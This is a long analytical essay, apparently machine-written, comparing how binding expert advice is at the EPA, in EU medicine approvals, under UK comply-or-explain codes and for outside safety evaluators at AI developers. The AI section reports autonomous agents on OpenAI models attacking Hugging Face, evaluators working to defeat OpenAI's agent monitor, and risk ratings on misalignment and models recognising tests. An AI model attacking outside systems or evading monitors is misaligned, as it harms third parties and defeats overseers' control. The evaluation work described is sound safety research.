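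We can't tell from the appointments what the new members will recommend, and some may well disagree with Zeldin. But every administration has the same incentive to choose sympathetic members. Foley Hoag suggests that repeated upheavals could make judges doubt the committee's objectivity and give its advice less weight. That would make packing the committee less useful, but courts would also discount the advice of a future committee that deserved their trust.

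An AI developer that can dismiss its evaluator could avoid a duty to explain in the same way. It could promise to explain every override, then end the contract after an unwelcome finding and hire a firm with more lenient methods. A duty to explain therefore needs some protection for the evaluator's position, such as a fixed term that the developer can't end early on its own.

Some of the dismissed advisers have regrouped as the Independent Clean Air Scientific Advisory Group, which plans to do the same work as the official committee, according to E&E News' *Dismissed EPA science advisers reconvene under nonprofits*. The group can publish its conclusions and submit them as public comments on a proposed standard. But section 307(d)(3) requires the EPA to explain its differences only with the committee the Administrator appoints.

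## Departing from a scientific opinion in the European Union

In the European Union, a scientific committee evaluates new medicines, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides whether companies may sell them. The Commission may depart from the committee's opinion if it gives detailed reasons, so its legal position is much like the EPA's. In practice it nearly always adopts the opinion, and when it has doubts it tends to send the question back to the scientists.

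### How the committee forms its opinion

The Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use is part of the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Each member state appoints one member, usually from its national medicines regulator. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004) sets out the EU-wide authorisation procedure, which is compulsory for medicines made by biotechnology and for new treatments for cancer, diabetes, rare diseases and several other conditions. The committee gives an opinion on every application under this procedure, so the Commission, unlike the FDA, can't avoid an unwelcome opinion by not asking for one.

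The committee has 210 days to give its opinion, or 150 if it accepts a company's request for a faster assessment of an especially important medicine. The clock stops while the company supplies missing data. The committee can also ask an official laboratory to test the medicine and require an inspection of the factory.

A company that receives an unfavourable opinion can ask for a re-examination. It has 15 days to give notice and 60 days from receiving the opinion to submit its detailed grounds. The committee then has another 60 days to reconsider, with a different member leading the work, and must attach its reasons to the final opinion.

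### How the Commission turns the opinion into a decision

The opinion has no legal effect until the Commission acts on it. The regulation allows up to 67 days between the final opinion and the decision.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The EMA sends the final opinion and its assessment report to the Commission, the member states and the company | 15 days |
| The Commission prepares a draft decision | 15 days |
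| Member states send written comments on the draft | 22 days, or as few as 5 if the matter is urgent |
| The Commission takes the final decision, once a standing committee of member states has given its view | 15 days |

If the draft decision differs from the scientific opinion, the Commission must attach "a detailed explanation of the reasons for the differences". Like the EPA, it must explain itself before the decision is final, when others can still object. But the regulation requires it to send the draft only to the member states and the company, and the scientists whose opinion it is rejecting have no formal right of reply.

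Member states can also block a draft, whether or not it follows the opinion. The Commission can't adopt a draft opposed by a qualified majority, which is at least 55% of the states with at least 65% of the EU's population. If no qualified majority supports or opposes a measure that protects human health, the Commission must amend the draft or take it to an appeal committee, where the states vote again.

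The regulation also requires the chair of the standing committee to suspend the procedure and return the application to the EMA if a member state's comments raise important new scientific or technical questions that the opinion didn't address. The Commission judges whether the questions meet that test. This is close to the duty to return to the panel that might have changed the aducanumab decision, but it is narrower because it depends on a member state raising the new question. If the Commission changed its own grounds and no state commented, it would only have to give an explanation.

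In April 2023 the Commission proposed replacing the regulation as part of a wider reform of EU pharmaceutical law. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on the reform in December 2025. The Commission's proposal cut the committee's time to 180 days but did not change the division of labour. It kept the requirement for a detailed explanation and added an express power for the Commission to return an opinion to the EMA "in duly justified cases", without waiting for a member state to raise a question.

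### Reasons at the scientific level of the opinion

The regulation doesn't specify how good the Commission's explanation must be. The leading case on this question concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed in small doses to make livestock grow faster. Denmark banned the practice because it feared that bacteria would become resistant and spread to people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition examined the Danish evidence and concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned the practice across the EU anyway.

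Pfizer was then the only producer of virginiamycin in the world, according to *Precautionary principle*, a commentary on the case. Pfizer sued, arguing that the Council had misjudged the risk. In *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002), the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, held that an EU institution may disregard a scientific opinion only if it gives specific reasons that address the opinion's findings and are of a scientific level at least commensurate with the opinion's. An institution may also rely on parts of the experts' analysis while rejecting their conclusion, as the Council had done.

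The court left it entirely to the institutions to decide how much risk society should accept. They can't demand zero risk or act on conjecture, but they needn't wait for conclusive proof of harm. The Council had enough evidence in this case and won.

The same standard formally applies whether an institution overrides a scientific opinion to be more cautious or to accept more risk. In practice, the standard is easier to meet for cautious overrides, because the Council needed only enough evidence to justify concern. To authorise a medicine that the committee had found ineffective, the Commission would have to show that the company had proved the medicine works, since the company bears the burden of proof.

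On the same day, the court decided a similar case about the Council's ban on bacitracin zinc, another feed antibiotic, which the Council had imposed without a scientific opinion on it. The court upheld both bans, according to its announcement, reprinted in Times Higher Education as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). But a summary of the bacitracin zinc judgment on Lexploria, a legal research site, describes the power to act without first consulting the committee as exceptional.

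Paskalev (2012), in *Taking Reasoning Seriously*, reads the Pfizer judgment as a way for judges to control experts and officials without becoming experts themselves. In his view, the court tested whether each step of the Council's reasoning followed from the one before, not whether its premises were scientifically true. This test is enough to detect when an institution has arbitrarily departed from scientific advice.

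In the hypothetical biological-weapons trial, the developer's objection about the instructor would meet this standard, because the evaluator can test it. An appeal to what competitors are doing would not, because their actions do not affect whether the model has crossed the threshold.

### A decision that followed the committee and still failed

In November 2002, two months after the Pfizer ruling, the same court ruled on a challenge to the Commission for following scientific advice rather than departing from it. In March 2000 the Commission had followed its medicines committee and ordered member states to withdraw several appetite suppressants. Artegodan, which sold one of them in Germany, challenged the order along with other companies. BAILII, a free archive of judgments, publishes the ruling.

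In 1996 the committee had accepted an average weight loss of two to five kilograms after short treatment as evidence that the drugs worked, and the Commission had kept them on the market. In 1999 the committee found that they lacked efficacy because nobody had shown a long-term effect. The data were the same except for two new studies, both too poor to add anything. The Commission told the court that the real change was a new consensus among doctors about how to judge obesity treatments.

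The Court of First Instance found that the Commission had no power to order the withdrawals. It also held that they would have been unlawful anyway, because a change in medical opinion can't justify withdrawing an authorised medicine unless new data support it. The court stressed in its press release that the data were "strictly identical" and that the assessment of acceptable risk hadn't changed.

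The judges reasoned that the Commission must consult the committee because the Commission is "not in a position to carry out scientific assessments" of a medicine itself. The committee's opinion doesn't bind the Commission, but it is "extremely important", so a legal flaw in the opinion makes the Commission's decision unlawful too.

The judges check that the committee functioned properly, that its opinion is consistent, and that it gives reasons with a comprehensible link between the evidence and the conclusion. They do not assess the medicine itself. If the committee departs significantly from expert reports that the company submitted, it must explain why, and the court applies this duty especially strictly when the science is uncertain. The Commission has a similar duty when it departs from the committee's opinion.

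### Open departures and referrals back

The Commission rarely departs openly from a scientific opinion. The best-known case is Orphacol, a treatment for a rare liver disorder, which the committee recommended in 2010 and the Commission refused in 2012. The Commission didn't need a rival scientific argument, because its main objection was about which legal route allowed an application with so little trial data. The General Court still annulled the refusal in July 2013, and the Commission authorised Orphacol that September.

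When the Commission doubts an opinion, sending it back is safer. It did this with ataluren (Translarna), a drug for some boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Ataluren had a conditional authorisation, which the EU grants on incomplete data and renews each year. In September 2023 the committee recommended against renewal because further trials had failed to confirm a benefit, and it repeated that recommendation in January 2024 after a re-examination. Patients' families objected strongly.

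In May 2024 the Commission declined to adopt the opinion and asked the committee to consider all the evidence again, including data from patient registries. The committee reached the same conclusion in June and confirmed it in October after another re-examination. The Commission ended the authorisation in March 2025.

The referral delayed the outcome without changing it. Ataluren stayed on the market for 18 months after the first negative opinion because its existing authorisation continued while the institutions deliberated. The delay benefited families who believed in the drug, but it was an unjustified cost to health systems if the committee was right.

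With the Alzheimer's antibody lecanemab, the delay instead kept a drug from patients who might have benefited. The committee opposed it in July 2024 because of brain swelling and bleeding. After a re-examination, it supported the drug in November for patients with no more than one copy of the APOE4 gene variant. In January 2025 the Commission asked whether newer safety information affected that opinion and whether the conditions for safe use were clear enough. The committee answered in February that its opinion needed no change, and the Commission authorised the drug in April.

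A referral back thus prolongs the existing situation. An AI developer that could return a finding to its evaluator would have a strong incentive to do so for a model already in service, but little incentive before a launch, which the referral would delay. A contract that allows referrals should therefore limit their number and specify which safeguards apply while the evaluator reconsiders.

### Binding in practice

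Like the advice of the EPA's committee, the opinion has some legal weight but isn't binding. It never takes effect by default, so it isn't a presumptive finding. If the Commission did nothing, a new medicine would stay off the market even after a favourable opinion.

Three features of the system make it very hard to depart from the opinion. One is that the law lets the Commission weigh little beyond what the opinion covers. As the court noted in Artegodan's case, authorisation must rest exclusively on quality, safety and efficacy, and the regulation leaves prices and reimbursement to member states. The committee's opinion already balances a medicine's benefits against its risks, so it covers nearly everything the Commission has to decide. The EPA's Administrator, by contrast, could accept the ozone panel's science and still choose a different margin of safety.

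Under the Pfizer standard, the Commission must also give scientific reasons for rejecting an opinion, even though, according to the same court, it can't carry out scientific assessments of medicines. It would have to find a credible scientific case elsewhere. Adopting an opinion takes far less work, because the Commission can attach the committee's conclusions to its decision and refer to them, as it did with the appetite suppressants.

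Finally, the governments that could block a draft have their own regulators on the committee. They can disagree with its majority, but most have little reason to reject an assessment that their own experts helped write.

Near-automatic adoption doesn't prove that the Commission feels bound, since it may simply find the experts convincing, as the FDA may with its panels. Ataluren is better evidence, because the Commission was reluctant and still reached the outcome the committee had first recommended, although the second review may have persuaded it. But the Commission almost never departs from an opinion and prefers a year's delay to open disagreement, so it is treating the opinion as binding for most purposes.

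### Who answers for the decision

The Pfizer court gave a constitutional reason for keeping opinions non-binding. It argued that scientists on a committee have scientific legitimacy but no democratic mandate or political responsibility, so the Commission, which answers to the European Parliament, should exercise public power. That argument is much weaker if the Commission adopts every opinion, because the committee can say it only advises and the Commission can say it followed the science. Paskalev complains more broadly that science-based regulation leads officials to defer to obscure expert bodies with even less legitimacy than the officials themselves.

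The arrangement still has advantages. If the Commission readily overrode its scientists, drug companies, patient groups and governments would lobby it on every disputed medicine. Some risk decisions are also better made by people who have read the whole file. And the formal separation still lets an injured company sue the Commission, whose decision a court can annul for a flaw in the committee's reasoning.

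Artegodan later claimed compensation from the Commission, but the court refused because the breach wasn't serious enough. The court did confirm, in the part of the ruling that Lexploria summarises, that the Commission may not order a withdrawal based on a new scientific criterion without new data or a new risk. The Commission could have seen from the committee's opinion, without any expertise in obesity, that there were no new data.

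A decision-maker that can't redo the science can still check whether the experts answered the right question, whether their conclusion follows from their evidence, and whether they changed their test without saying so. Paskalev describes a case in which the last check mattered. The EU's food safety authority had supported a genetically modified potato on the grounds that it was unlikely to spread antibiotic resistance to people and that the antibiotics concerned weren't important in medicine. When the World Health Organization classed those antibiotics as very important, the authority kept its conclusion and argued that either ground alone was enough.

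The Commission authorised the potato in 2010. The General Court annulled the authorisation in 2013 because the Commission had obtained a further opinion from the authority but hadn't resubmitted its amended drafts to the member states' committees. That opinion had become part of the basis for the decision, so the states were entitled to vote on the amended drafts.

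## Comply or explain in company governance codes

Under comply or explain, companies on the London Stock Exchange must publish their reasons when they depart from a provision of the UK's governance code. Shareholders, not a court or regulator, decide whether those reasons are good enough. By contrast, a court can strike down a decision by the EPA or the European Commission if its reasons for departing from scientific advice are too weak. An AI developer could adopt comply or explain without waiting for legislation, which makes it a tempting model for responding to outside safety findings.

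### From the Cadbury Report to the 2024 Code

Comply or explain comes from a committee chaired by Sir Adrian Cadbury, which reported in 1992 after British scandals such as the collapse of Polly Peck and Robert Maxwell's looting of his companies' pension funds. The committee wrote a short code of best practice for boards, which it preferred to legislation because it feared that companies would obey the letter of a statute and ignore its spirit.

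In 1998 the Combined Code merged Cadbury's recommendations with those of later committees. After several revisions it became the UK Corporate Governance Code. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the regulator for accounting and audit, now maintains it. The current version dates from 2024 and applies to financial years starting on or after 1 January 2025, except for a provision on internal controls that took effect a year later.

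The Code contains broad principles, which every company must apply, and more specific provisions, which are subject to comply or explain. Under Provision 19, for example, a chair should leave the post within nine years of first joining the board. A company may depart from a provision, but the listing rules of the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates Britain's financial markets, require it to explain why.

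Many other countries have copied the approach, and British regulators are still extending it. According to Mondaq's *Corporate Law Update* (2026), the Financial Conduct Authority had planned to make some of its new sustainability disclosures mandatory, but after consultation it decided that all of them will be on a comply-or-explain basis from 2027.

### Why investors judge the reasons

The case for leaving the judgement to shareholders is that they own the company and lose money if its board is bad. They also know more than a regulator about whether an unusual arrangement suits the business. CFA Institute's *To Comply or Not to Comply?* (2012) explains that investors who dislike an explanation can take it up with the company or sell their shares. They can also vote against directors at the annual meeting. A board that expects such a reaction should either follow the provision or have a good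 reason not to.

In 2011 the European Commission suggested that regulators should decide whether explanations are adequate. The CFA Institute, which represents investment professionals, warned that this would lead to more prescriptive rules and weaken shareholders' rights. The FRC also rejected the idea.

Auditors provide only a limited check. In *A typology for exploring the quality of explanations for non-compliance*, Shrives and Brennan (2015) studied reports by the FTSE 350, the largest companies on the London market, for 2004/5 and 2011/12. Auditors had to review whether companies disclosed departures from nine of the Code's provisions, but not whether the explanations made sense. No auditor objected in either year.

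### What a good explanation contains

The European Commission eventually left the judgement with investors and advised companies on what to tell them. In Recommendation 2014/208/EU, it asks a company to name each provision it has departed from and to state:

- how it departed from the provision;
- why it did so;
- how it reached the decision internally;
- when it expects to comply, if the departure is temporary;
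- what it did instead, where applicable, and how that serves the provision's purpose or good governance more generally.

The FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026) has a similar checklist, which covers the background, a convincing rationale, any risks and how the company will reduce them, a timescale, and understandable language. Unlike the Commission, the FRC doesn't ask how the company reached its decision, which matters if the people who decided had something to gain. Its request for risks is still valuable, because a company can sincerely explain a departure without mentioning what might go wrong.

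Both explanations below are invented. In each, a company has kept its chair more than nine years after she joined the board.

| Boilerplate | Specific |
|---|---|
| "The Board has carefully reviewed the Chair's tenure. It is satisfied that her experience and deep knowledge of the business continue to serve the best interests of the company and its shareholders." | "Our chair passed nine years on the board in March 2026, so we have departed from Provision 19. The successor we had chosen withdrew in January because of illness. The other directors discussed an extension without her and approved it by five votes to two. The two opponents feared that directors she had recruited would not challenge her, so the senior independent director now runs all board appointments. She will leave at the annual meeting in May 2027." |

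The boilerplate explanation would fit any company with a long-serving chair, in any year, and no later event could prove it wrong. A specific explanation can still be bad, but shareholders can judge this one because it contains facts they can check and a date they can hold the board to. The board also discloses in it that two directors disagreed, and a shareholder might well conclude that those two were right.

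### How often companies explain themselves properly

The most detailed early evidence comes from *Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2005), a working paper on 245 non-financial companies in the FTSE 350. The paper checks 1,286 annual reports from 1998 to 2004 against eight provisions of the Combined Code, on matters such as independent directors and executives' contracts. It then sorts the explanations for non-compliance by whether they contain specific, verifiable facts about the company.

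The share of companies departing from at least one of the eight provisions of the Code fell from more than 90% at the start of the period to 44% by 2004. But companies gave no reason for 17% of departures, although the Code required one. For a typical provision, about two departures in ten had a specific explanation, two had none and six had an unconvincing one. Reuters, for example, wrote in 1999 that it had not named a senior independent director because it considered the appointment "unnecessary at present".

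If anything, these figures are generous to the companies, because the researchers counted any specific explanation as good without assessing whether it made business sense. The version published five years later, *Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010), again found rising compliance and frequent use of standard explanations.

Shrives and Brennan's results suggest that explanations had not improved much by 2011/12. Departures from the Code fell from 537 in 2004/5 to 253 in 2011/12, but the share without a specific explanation rose from 55% to 60%. In about a quarter of cases, the explanation was missing or inadequate. The researchers also ran 32 explanations for combining the roles of chair and chief executive through plagiarism software. The overlaps came from the wording of the Code itself, so there was little sign that companies had copied each other.

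At about the same time, the accounting firm Grant Thornton found that 72% of the 144 companies that departed from the Code gave details of why, according to FM magazine's *Corporate governance improves slowly in the UK, research shows*. This is higher than Shrives and Brennan's 40%, probably because the two studies differed in what they counted as an adequate explanation, since a company can give details that would apply equally to its competitors. But Grant Thornton also found that two-thirds of the 73 companies that had departed in consecutive years left their explanation unchanged.

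The FRC now reviews the reports of 100 companies each year. According to FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025), the number disclosing at least one departure from the Code fell from 73 in 2022 to 63, then 28, then 25. Part of the fall came from a provision on executives' pensions. Many companies used to depart from it, but only three did in 2025. The number disclosing a departure then rose to 39 in the first review under the 2024 Code, according to FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (November 2026).

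The FRC doesn't regard fewer departures as a success. In March 2026 it complained that some people had turned the Code into a compliance exercise, and urged investors and their voting advisers to view well-explained departures favourably. Many of the departures in the 2026 review must have happened before that guidance appeared, although it may have made companies more willing to admit them. That willingness affects all these counts, because the FRC has found several companies that claimed full compliance when they had clearly departed from a provision.

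Companies have become better at identifying their departures from the code than at justifying them. Macfarlanes' *Corporate Law Update* (2026) reports that nearly all the companies in the 2026 review named the provision they had departed from, but that the FRC thought their explanations could be better. The FRC's *What constitutes an explanation under Comply or Explain* (2012) made much the same criticism, describing a minority of explanations as "rather perfunctory".

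### Whether investors react to bad explanations

Companies have little reason to write better explanations if nobody reads them. Arcot and colleagues used share prices to test whether anyone does. They compared companies that complied or gave specific explanations with companies that gave general explanations or none. The first group's shares returned about 5% more a year, and over 12% more after adjusting for company size and share price relative to book value.

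If investors had treated a poor explanation as a warning, they would have marked the shares down straight away, and later returns should have been similar. The researchers conclude that investors had not noticed. The exact size of the gap deserves some scepticism because they didn't adjust for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising, which they thought could matter. However, other evidence in the study supports their conclusion. Companies that gave a vague explanation rarely replaced it with a specific one and usually repeated it until they switched to full compliance, which suggests that any pressure from investors was to comply.

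The supermarket chain Morrisons departed from six of the eight provisions and had no audit committee and no non-executive directors, the outsiders who are supposed to challenge management. Shareholders apparently didn't object while the company did well. In July 2004, after taking over its rival Safeway, Morrisons issued its first profit warning, and three more followed. Shareholders began pressing for change only then. The first non-executive director arrived in March 2005, and by July the shares had lagged the FTSE 100 index by nearly 40%.

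Arcot and colleagues therefore recommend keeping flexibility only where companies make good use of it. For each provision, they compared the number of specific explanations with the number of missing ones. Two provisions on non-executive directors had more missing explanations than specific ones and compliance of at least 95%, so the researchers thought making them compulsory would lose little.

### An AI developer departing from a safety finding

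In the hypothetical biological-weapons case, the developer objects to the evaluator's finding because an instructor was close to the volunteers. Under comply or explain, the developer could either install the stronger safeguards or publish that objection and launch without them. Whether the rule would restrain the developer depends on who reads the objection and what they can do about it.

Shareholders can judge most governance disputes with ordinary business sense and published facts. Few people can judge whether an instructor's presence spoils a biology trial, and the details that would help them may be too dangerous to publish. The public could still recognise boilerplate, such as a statement that the company's experts are confident in its safeguards, but would find it harder to spot a specific explanation that was wrong. The evaluator could at least partly fix this weakness by publishing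 a reply, if its contract allows.

Giving the public power over the developer is harder. Shareholders elect the directors and can sell their shares, but someone who neither owns shares in the developer nor buys its products has no investment or business to withdraw. Even shareholders may have little say if a founder holds most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta.

Governance problems also tend to develop slowly enough for an annual report and an annual vote to catch some of them. A chair who stays on the board for a tenth year, for example, rarely does sudden, serious harm to the company. But a dangerous model can be misused from the day it launches, and an explanation published that day gives nobody time to object. The developer could publish its reasons some weeks earlier, but readers would have to react much faster than Morrisons' shareholders did.

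The most serious difference is in who suffers if the explanation is wrong. Morrisons' shareholders had tolerated the weak board and bore much of the cost. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, most of the victims will have no stake in the developer. Its shareholders can lose no more than they invested, and they gain directly from a launch on schedule. They might understand the evaluator's finding, have enough time to react, and still want the company to override it.

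Large pension and index funds are a partial exception. They own shares across the whole economy, so a catastrophe would cause them losses far beyond their holding in one developer. But they would have to act on a remote danger before any loss had occurred, and investors have a poor record of doing so, even when the danger has been to a single company's profits.

Although all four conditions hold reasonably well for shareholders in ordinary governance disputes, most explanations were vague or missing. An AI developer's explanations to the general public would probably be worse.

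In the British system, investors who ignore explanations and simply count departures push companies towards compliance. The FRC dislikes this because a provision may not suit every company, but the same pressure could be useful with a safety finding, where unthinking compliance usually just leads to some unnecessary safeguards. Comply or explain might therefore restrain a developer even if its explanations were poor, provided that some powerful audience disliked departures whatever the explanation.

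### Customers, insurers, employees and governments

Defenders of comply or explain can reply that the general public doesn't have to do the enforcing, because a published departure would alert readers with more expertise and influence.

Large customers can threaten to switch suppliers, and some could make compliance with outside findings a condition of purchase. This would work best for dangers to the customers themselves, such as a model that attacks its user's network. A bank that buys a model to write software has less reason to drop it over the risk that it might help a stranger make a weapon, especially if the alternative writes worse software.

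Insurers read risk assessments for a living and can raise the premium or refuse cover before anything goes wrong. They care about harm to third parties if the developer would be liable for it, but only up to the policy limit, and the worst catastrophes would exceed any limit they could afford to offer. A developer could also go without cover unless a law or contract required it.

Employees come closest to meeting all the conditions. Some understand the evidence better than any outsider, can see information the company withholds, and would live with the consequences like everyone else. Skilled researchers are also hard to replace. However, employees often own shares in the company, may have signed confidentiality agreements, and can lose their jobs by objecting. Resigning removes the people most willing to object, as it did when FDA advisers resigned over aducanumab.

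Governments have the strongest claim to act for people who neither own a developer's shares nor buy its products. They can hire specialists, read secret material and order a developer to stop, if the law gives them that power. But a government that rules on whether the developer's reason is good enough takes on the role the European Commission proposed for regulators in 2011, and the arrangement is no longer comply or explain in the British sense. If officials can only read the explanation, they are in much the same position as the public.

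These groups could still make up for some of each other's weaknesses. An insurer that lacks biological expertise could rely on the evaluator's reply, and a government customer could refuse to buy the model until the developer answered that reply. For that to work, the developer would have to send them the evaluator's finding and its own explanation early enough for them to act before the launch.

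## What an outside finding can do at an AI developer today

Anthropic and OpenAI now let some outside evaluators see internal data and publish their conclusions. Neither company has promised to act on those conclusions, so findings about capability thresholds are advisory. EU law comes closest to a stronger rule, since an expert panel's warning can lead to an order that a developer must obey.

### Who decides inside the companies

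Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on its risk assessments, but others can object. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists the chief science officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust among those who can veto big advances in capability. The Trust's members own no shares in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The Trust can also request an external review of a risk report, but it had not done so for the August 2026 report when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*. He reads the policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments because the company can change it at any time.

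Anthropic also judges its own progress toward the safety goals it sets. In February 2026 it set the goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early, after the company compared its automated system with its bounties. The company may well be right that it met the goal.

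Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews the evidence on a model and recommends what safeguards it needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board can reverse leadership's decision. The group may ask outside experts for an opinion. An outsider's finding therefore reaches the decision-makers as one input to an internal group that itself only advises. FDA panels also only advise, but they vote in public on questions the agency has put to them directly.

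### METR's terms at Anthropic

The arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 gives outsiders far more access than this. Reuters reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

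METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator may publicly challenge |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

Anthropic cannot veto what METR concludes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. Reuters describes customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as off limits to METR, but CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists them as things Anthropic may redact. An evaluator that has read a passage can judge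 whether the company had a good reason to remove it much more easily than one that never saw the document.

The reported terms do not let METR stop or delay a model, nor do they require Anthropic to answer a finding it rejects. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access better than its authority, because a bank inspector works for a regulator that can order the bank to change course, while METR can only publish. Publishing still has some value, because a well-informed critic is now free to reply if a company gives a specious reason for an override.

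Evaluators in the first tier don't have that freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in that tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. If it thought the company's account was too generous, it would currently need the company's permission to publish that view. An independent reader would be especially useful for this chapter because Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). SecureBio has already published a pilot review of the previous report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving the group more access and wider publication rights after this one.

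### The negotiations over editorial control

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed, and a week later it announced the METR terms.

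The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would carry trade secrets to rivals. The negotiators discussed having company employees observe the evaluators, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. But an employee may not voice a safety concern while a colleague is listening. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose redactions and limits on access.

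Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but with new evaluators it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

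A company can truthfully say that it doesn't change an evaluator's conclusions while still keeping the evidence for them from the public. Reuters saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. The effect of such a restriction depends largely on what counts as confidential, and confidential information overlaps heavily with safety evidence. For instance, competitors would value knowing how quickly a company's own AI is speeding up its research, which is also what Anthropic's automated-research threshold measures.

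### Outside reviewers at OpenAI

OpenAI has promised embedded evaluators too, but the outside work there in 2026 was mostly short visits and tests. That July, autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, investigated. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

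OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the two groups' report. The groups also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also admitted that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls on drafting and redaction. An evaluator that depends on future invitations may soften its report even if nobody has the power to censor it.

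METR's *Updates* describes a later, deeper project in October, in which one employee each from METR and Redwood spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents for misbehaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities.

Time is often the tighter limit before a launch. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before the public release, but SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its assessment. According to a disclosure standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. A finding that a model "probably hasn't" crossed a threshold means much less after four days of testing than after twenty, and giving it more force would not fix that.

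### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's periodic risk reports show what an advisory finding can achieve when the evaluator has good access. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish it.

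Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It also pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research well before it could automate all of it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the report to go on. It was persuaded by evidence that arrived after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

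METR agreed that the risk was very low but criticized Anthropic's report. A yes-or-no vote on the risk would have recorded only the agreement. METR instead published two versions of its review, one of the report as first received and one that allowed for the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and recommended the first to readers. The review seems to have improved the report, and the two versions let outsiders see what the original had got wrong. The review didn't affect what Anthropic did with the model, but it had little reason to, since METR and Anthropic agreed on the risk.

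In its next report, published in mid-August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers don't intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases that rating on a chain of claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The report also includes a review of this assessment by Claude, but that does not replace an outside review. The report covers Anthropic's models up to 15 July, and METR's review of the section appeared more than three months later, on 20 October.

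The August rating for automated research was "low". It is unclear whether that was a change, because METR had reported the February claim as "very low", while *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes the rating as unchanged. The report expresses less confidence in the rating than before because the best task-based tests no longer distinguished between models. METR and Anthropic came to disagree about this section.

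The August report put the acceleration in Anthropic's progress at "less than a factor of 2". Rodriguez reports that METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. The published statement was literally accurate, but few readers would have guessed that the figure was so close to 2. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk but doubted the company's conclusion about the threshold.

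METR did this work under older and weaker terms than those of 15 October. METR states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review, and that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. The same terms applied to a separate report of about 100 pages on the acceleration itself. Mowshowitz recounts that METR drew on benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys and about 15 interviews, and that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Redactions had mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of four developers. There, METR could say that none of the companies had withheld anything important to its conclusions, apart from what the report explicitly noted.

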